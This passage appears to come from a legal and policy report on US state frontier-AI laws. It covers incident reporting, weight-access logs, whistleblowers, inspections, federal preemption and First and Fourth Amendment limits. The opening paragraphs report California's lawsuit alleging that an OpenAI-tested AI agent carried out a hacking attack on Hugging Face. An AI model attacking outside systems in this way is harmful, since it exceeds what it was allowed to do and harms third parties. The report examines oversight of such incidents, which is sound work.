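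Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state reportedly claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law. These older laws let him ask the court to change how OpenAI works, which SB 53's penalty section does not provide for. The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue, install monitoring, and secure its testing environments.

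The state is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. If the court counted each incident as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. It might instead count every customer who saw a misleading statement, which could produce a far larger sum.

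The case already shows how hard it is to get evidence. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing CyberScoop, the complaint accuses OpenAI of obstruction and describes its response as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages.

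OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, is cooperating with the attorney general, and is being singled out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. At least eight other states are suing OpenAI, but their suits concern ChatGPT's effects on children and other users. Alabama and the FTC have opened investigations that include OpenAI, but neither appears to have sued over the Hugging Face attack.

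### Rules that would make concealment harder

The simplest remedy is a law requiring developers, at a minimum, to record every access to a complete set of weights and keep the records for, say, five years. Officials could then penalize a missing log without proving what it had contained. Storage would cost little, since a million one-kilobyte entries take up a gigabyte. Full records of what every AI agent did would take up far more. The logs would also need guarding, because they would be useful to a thief.

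The time limit could start when a competent developer *should have known* of a breach, so that companies don't benefit from not looking. American health-privacy rules already do this, treating a breach as discovered once reasonable diligence would have revealed it. The drawback is that courts would be judging in hindsight. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, and a court would have to decide what a competent team would have understood on each date.

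A "should have known" rule could encourage concealment if it came with daily penalties. In the earlier example, someone used a contractor's account to copy the weights on 9 March, and an auditor found the log entry the following January. If the developer should have noticed in March, it would be about 300 days late when it learned of the theft, and an honest report would expose it to a penalty of up to $300 million.

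The law would solve this problem if it waived the penalty for lateness whenever a developer reported within 72 hours of actually learning of a breach. This protection could also make disclosure cheaper. If the cost fell from $50 million to $20 million, a $300 million fine would deter concealment once the chance of discovery exceeded one in 15. The protection should cover only the late report, because otherwise a careless company could escape the consequences of the poor security behind the breach by confessing quickly. Companies will find this narrower protection less attractive.

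Unannounced checks would make it harder to fix problems just before a visit, but they would still miss a lot. If engineers silenced an alarm for three weeks, four visits on random days of the year would have about a 21% chance of catching it, and twelve visits about 51%. Each visit also interrupts work and brings outsiders close to the model weights at short notice. Inspectors could do some checks remotely, for example by demanding the log for a randomly chosen day within an hour.

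### Employees who report a hidden breach

Employees may be the most likely source of a tip about a hidden breach. Suppose 20 people know about it and each has a 5% chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If managers limit that knowledge to four people, the chance falls to 19%.

SB 53 protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation. "Covered employees", whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that "covered" could mean most security staff or only a small safety team.

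These rules might not cover an engineer who finds an unreported theft of weights. If nobody has been injured, the developer may not have broken its reporting duty. She would then need to be a covered employee and have reason to believe that the theft created a catastrophic risk. A thief's plan to use the model in cyberattacks might not count as such a risk, because a person would be directing the model.

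California legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protection, although companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliation. Covered employees can sue for damages and legal fees, and a court can order the employer to stop retaliating, but a lawsuit may take years.

Illinois largely copied California's rules and also lets employees report to its emergency management agency. Connecticut adopted similar protections, which took effect on 1 October. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, so employees there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Kodama and Chen explain that employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection since August 2026. Signatories of the Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports systemic risks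 they learned about through work for the company, a group that seems to include contractors.

Large developers in California and Illinois must also provide an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously, update the person who raised the concern every month, and report to directors every quarter. Anonymity is hard to preserve when only a few people knew about the breach.

### Regulators' staff and expertise

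A tip is useful only if someone in government can understand it. In November 2025, Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). His office has since investigated and sued OpenAI, but a trial would require specialists who can challenge the company's engineers.

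The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but has no clear power to order a developer to change anything. The attorney general can sue over a violation but has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues list how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will determine how California manages AI risks for years.

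New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their schemes. The agencies won't have to compete for money in the state budget each year, but a small number of companies will pay the whole cost and have a reason to object to every new hire. The New York State Senate's text also lets the new office write rules, including rules requiring more information after an incident. The office could use this power to ask for the log entries and root cause that the first short report leaves out.

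### Developers and servers abroad

SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California. According to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025), the state is expected to apply it to companies that sell AI products there. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A foreign developer with American customers and offices has something to lose if it ignores a penalty, but one that only publishes its weights online may have no American assets to seize.

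The EU has more leverage, even over a company with no European assets, because the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw its model from the European market. Developers outside the EU must also generally appoint a representative there whom officials can contact. But an order to withdraw a model does little about weights that people have already downloaded.

Evidence can also be hard to obtain when it is held abroad. An American developer may keep a copy of its weights with a foreign cloud company, which holds the network and building records needed to check the developer's own log. The state laws place their duties on the developer, so officials might need a foreign court's help to get those records, and the cloud company could delete them first. A law could require developers to use only hosts that agree by contract to keep these records and admit auditors. Small cloud companies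 might refuse such terms, and local privacy law might still prevent some records from leaving the country.

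## Could preemption or constitutional challenges undo these rules?

A developer that objects to a state's audit requirement or reporting deadline can lobby Congress to preempt the law, or it can ask a court to strike the law down as unconstitutional.

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, because the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution ranks valid federal law above state law. Congress can preempt expressly, by stating in a statute which state laws it displaces. Courts can also find implied preemption if federal rules fill a whole field, if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Different reporting deadlines do not make it impossible to obey both laws, because a company can meet a 15-day limit and a 72-hour limit by reporting within 72 hours.

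Courts have traditionally presumed that Congress does not preempt state law unless it clearly intends to. Since 2016, however, the Supreme Court has not applied that presumption to express preemption clauses, so their exact wording matters a great deal.

| Federal move | Status in December 2026 | Effect on state frontier AI laws today |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Signed December 2025 | Directs lawsuits and withholds some funds, but voids no law |
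| White House legislative framework | Recommendation to Congress, March 2026 | None |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed July 2026 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9 | Introduced July 2026 | None |
| Trahan's revision | Summary published 19 November, full text unpublished | None |

### The executive order and the FTC

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 called for a Justice Department task force whose only job is to contest state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

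The order cannot void a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge. One argument the order suggests is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let stand a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 also treats Californian and out-of-state developers the same, which helps California defend it.

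The FTC voted 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on its proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast describes the proposal as preempting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement sets out an agency's reading of the law and does not bind courts. The preemption theory also fits audits poorly, because Trump's order asked the FTC to address state laws that make AI systems change truthful answers, and checking who can copy a weights file does not affect a system's answers.

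The administration can still weaken or block state rules without winning in court. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. In February, the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

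### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Congress could preempt state rules, which the order cannot do. Section 9 of the July bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, third-party audits, or incident reporting. States would keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act, and the Illinois act as examples of laws the clause targets.

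The bill does not define "new", and whether it preempts the Illinois audit mandate depends on what the word means. If "new" means adopted after the federal act, the mandate survives because Illinois enacted it in 2026, but the state could not strengthen it later. Even then, if Congress passes the bill in 2027, a developer could argue that a duty starting in 2028 is new. If "new" means additional to federal law, the bill preempts the mandate. The second reading seems more likely, since the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them and the sponsors had existing laws in mind.

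SB 53's incident reporting faces the same uncertainty. Section 9 covers reports of "unauthorized access to or exfiltration of model weights". California could keep its 15-day rule under the first reading but would lose it under the second. Under either reading, the state could not adopt the 48-hour deadline that its advisers recommended in November if Congress acted first. SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers would probably survive, because the clause covers reports by developers. California's suit against OpenAI would probably survive too, because it relies on general laws about nuisance and unfair competition.

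Section 9 would take effect immediately, but the federal duties would start later. Suppose the bill became law in June 2027 and courts adopted the second reading. California's reporting duty would end at once, but the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have until December to open the channel for federal reports. If stolen weights led to a death in August, the developer might have no regulator to report to, though it would have to tell law enforcement about any imminent danger. The Illinois audits would never start, and developers would not need to hire a federal auditor until June 2028.

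Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects to this gap and expects the federal market for outside assessments to take years to develop. In a statement on Capitol Releases, AVERI, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. Congress could do this simply by ending each state duty on the day the matching federal duty begins.

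ARI also warns that courts may apply the clause to patient and consumer safety laws. The text gives some grounds for this warning because its incident-reporting category covers safety incidents involving any "AI model", not only frontier models. A state might therefore be unable to require the developer of a small medical system to report dangerous errors.

The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. Keith reports that Utah's Doug Fiefia complained on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more strongly to permanent preemption.

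### Trahan's revision and the meaning of "more protective"

Trahan's November summary calls for "floor preemption", meaning that federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but allowing stricter ones.

If the revision keeps the July bill's reporting terms, it would preempt SB 53's current incident rule, which allows more time than the federal rule and covers a theft of weights only after an injury. The recommended 48-hour deadline would make the two rules harder to compare, because California would then require faster reports but cover fewer thefts, unless it also dropped the injury condition.

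The Illinois audit is harder to classify because it checks more than the federal compliance audit would, but exempts some companies and gives auditors less access. A judge who compared the laws as a whole could strike down the Illinois mandate, while one who compared them provision by provision could keep its broader checks and also apply the federal access rules.

It is unclear who would make that judgment. Existing federal laws offer several models:

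- Federal health-privacy rules preserve "more stringent" state laws, and courts apply a definition written by the health department.
- Under a 1999 financial-privacy law, a federal agency determines whether a state law gives consumers greater protection.
- Under the Clean Air Act, California itself determines that its car-emission standards are at least as protective overall as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency must then grant a waiver unless it finds one of a few specified faults.

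If courts decide the question, litigation could take years and produce different answers in different states. The Under Secretary could decide faster, but would be part of an administration that has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. Congress could avoid much of the problem by listing what counts as more protective, such as a shorter deadline, a wider set of reportable events or a more thorough audit. It could then preserve each such provision unless a company could not obey both laws.

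Broadband Breakfast asks whether the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, would accept a federal floor, since developers may still face different duties in different states.

### What the November elections change

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The party can therefore advance Trahan's revision without Obernolte, and a bill that simply overrides state laws has become less likely. The Senate already rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by 99 to 1 in July 2025.

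But Trump remains president, and Democrats would need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House's March framework asks Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposes a new federal body to regulate AI broadly. Trump might object to both the floor and the new Under Secretary.

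Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December. At the 1 December panel, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

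States may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and won the attorney general's office in five states, including Ohio and Texas. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards that outsiders verify.

### One national rule or many state rules

Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argues that companies need a consistent national approach. He points to state laws that require age checks while restricting the data needed to perform them, and warns that compliance costs could drive small businesses out of some states. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

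About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA assumes preemption would bring. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the cost of auditing a few large developers. Schruers' examples don't fit frontier laws well either. California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical wording, and their thresholds exempt small companies from the heavier duties.

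A better argument for national rules is that catastrophic risk crosses state lines. A thief in one state could use stolen weights against a hospital in another, and the federal government has the intelligence services and foreign contacts to respond. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks while states handle issues such as deepfakes and fraud. Trahan's office has argued that joint enforcement would keep Washington from becoming a "single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026)).

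Fiefia argues for state rules because Congress has not acted and states can test designs for it to build on. He was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter opposing the June draft's freeze. Butler wants Congress to identify the strongest state protections and match them. States have not experimented much so far, since New York and Illinois copied most of California's law, including its injury condition. But Illinois added an audit requirement that Congress has not yet adopted, and a preemption clause that voided it before 2028 would end that experiment before it produced results.

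The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) opposed the June draft but favoured a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

### Limits on compelled inspection

Even if Congress does not preempt state laws, those laws must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this rule because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment.

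The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* it said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It declined to add hotels, although they need licences and follow many rules. AI developers would be unlikely to qualify, since the first rules specific to them are only months old.

The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, and the Illinois auditor is a private firm that the developer hires. A developer could still invoke it, because in 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches when federal rules required or strongly encouraged them. If a developer refused to show an auditor an access log, the Illinois attorney general would have to sue, so a judge would hear the objection before imposing a penalty. Under the federal bill, penalties for denying access to an IVO could grow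 by $1 million a day while the developer argued its case, which a court might see as punishing it for seeking review.

A legislature could avoid this by letting the developer challenge a demand within a few days and suspending penalties until a judge rules, while requiring the developer to preserve the log in the meantime. *Patel* supports this approach because the Court accepted that police could guard a hotel register until a hearing. Each demand should also name the records and explain their relevance, since a federal judge in 2019 blocked a New York City law that required home-rental platforms to hand over data on nearly all their listings every month.

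Surprise inspections need a different procedure, because a warning gives managers time to prepare. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court required warrants for workplace safety inspections when the employer objects, but allowed judges to issue them under a neutral inspection plan, without evidence of a specific violation. Judges can also issue these warrants without telling the company first. AI inspectors could get similar warrants to check, unannounced, how well a developer secures its model weights.

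### Limits on compelled publication

The First Amendment limits what a government can force a company to say. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express views on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

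Courts are more lenient when a law makes a business disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about its own services. The date of a theft and the number of people who can copy a model's weights are facts. Whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is partly a prediction, and a developer might argue that having to publish a framework forces it to take a side in a public dispute. The state would answer that the framework describes the company's own procedures and that the law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and damage, so the developer need not adopt the state's opinion of AI. The state has the better argument on security practices, but the outcome for published risk assessments is less certain.

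Audit summaries are open to constitutional challenge because the developer must publish someone else's criticism of it. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the SEC could not make companies declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a label about minerals that finance armed groups in Congo. A legislature could reduce the risk by having the auditor send its findings to the regulator, which would publish its own summary. Confidential incident reports are easier to defend than public statements, particularly if developers must report times, files and accounts rather than opinions. A severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part, could preserve the audit requirement even if a court struck down the duty to publish the results.

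Publication can also expose trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to protect. The state laws provide for redactions, which reduce that risk. Withholding an auditor's evidence from the public is easier to justify than withholding it from the regulator.

The closest court test so far concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, three days before the law took effect, claiming that it compelled speech and took trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. Broadband Breakfast's account of the federal campaign mentions the suits over Colorado's AI Act but none against SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act. If developers sue just before the Illinois audit requirement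 takes effect, as xAI did with AB 2013, a challenge could come in late 2027.
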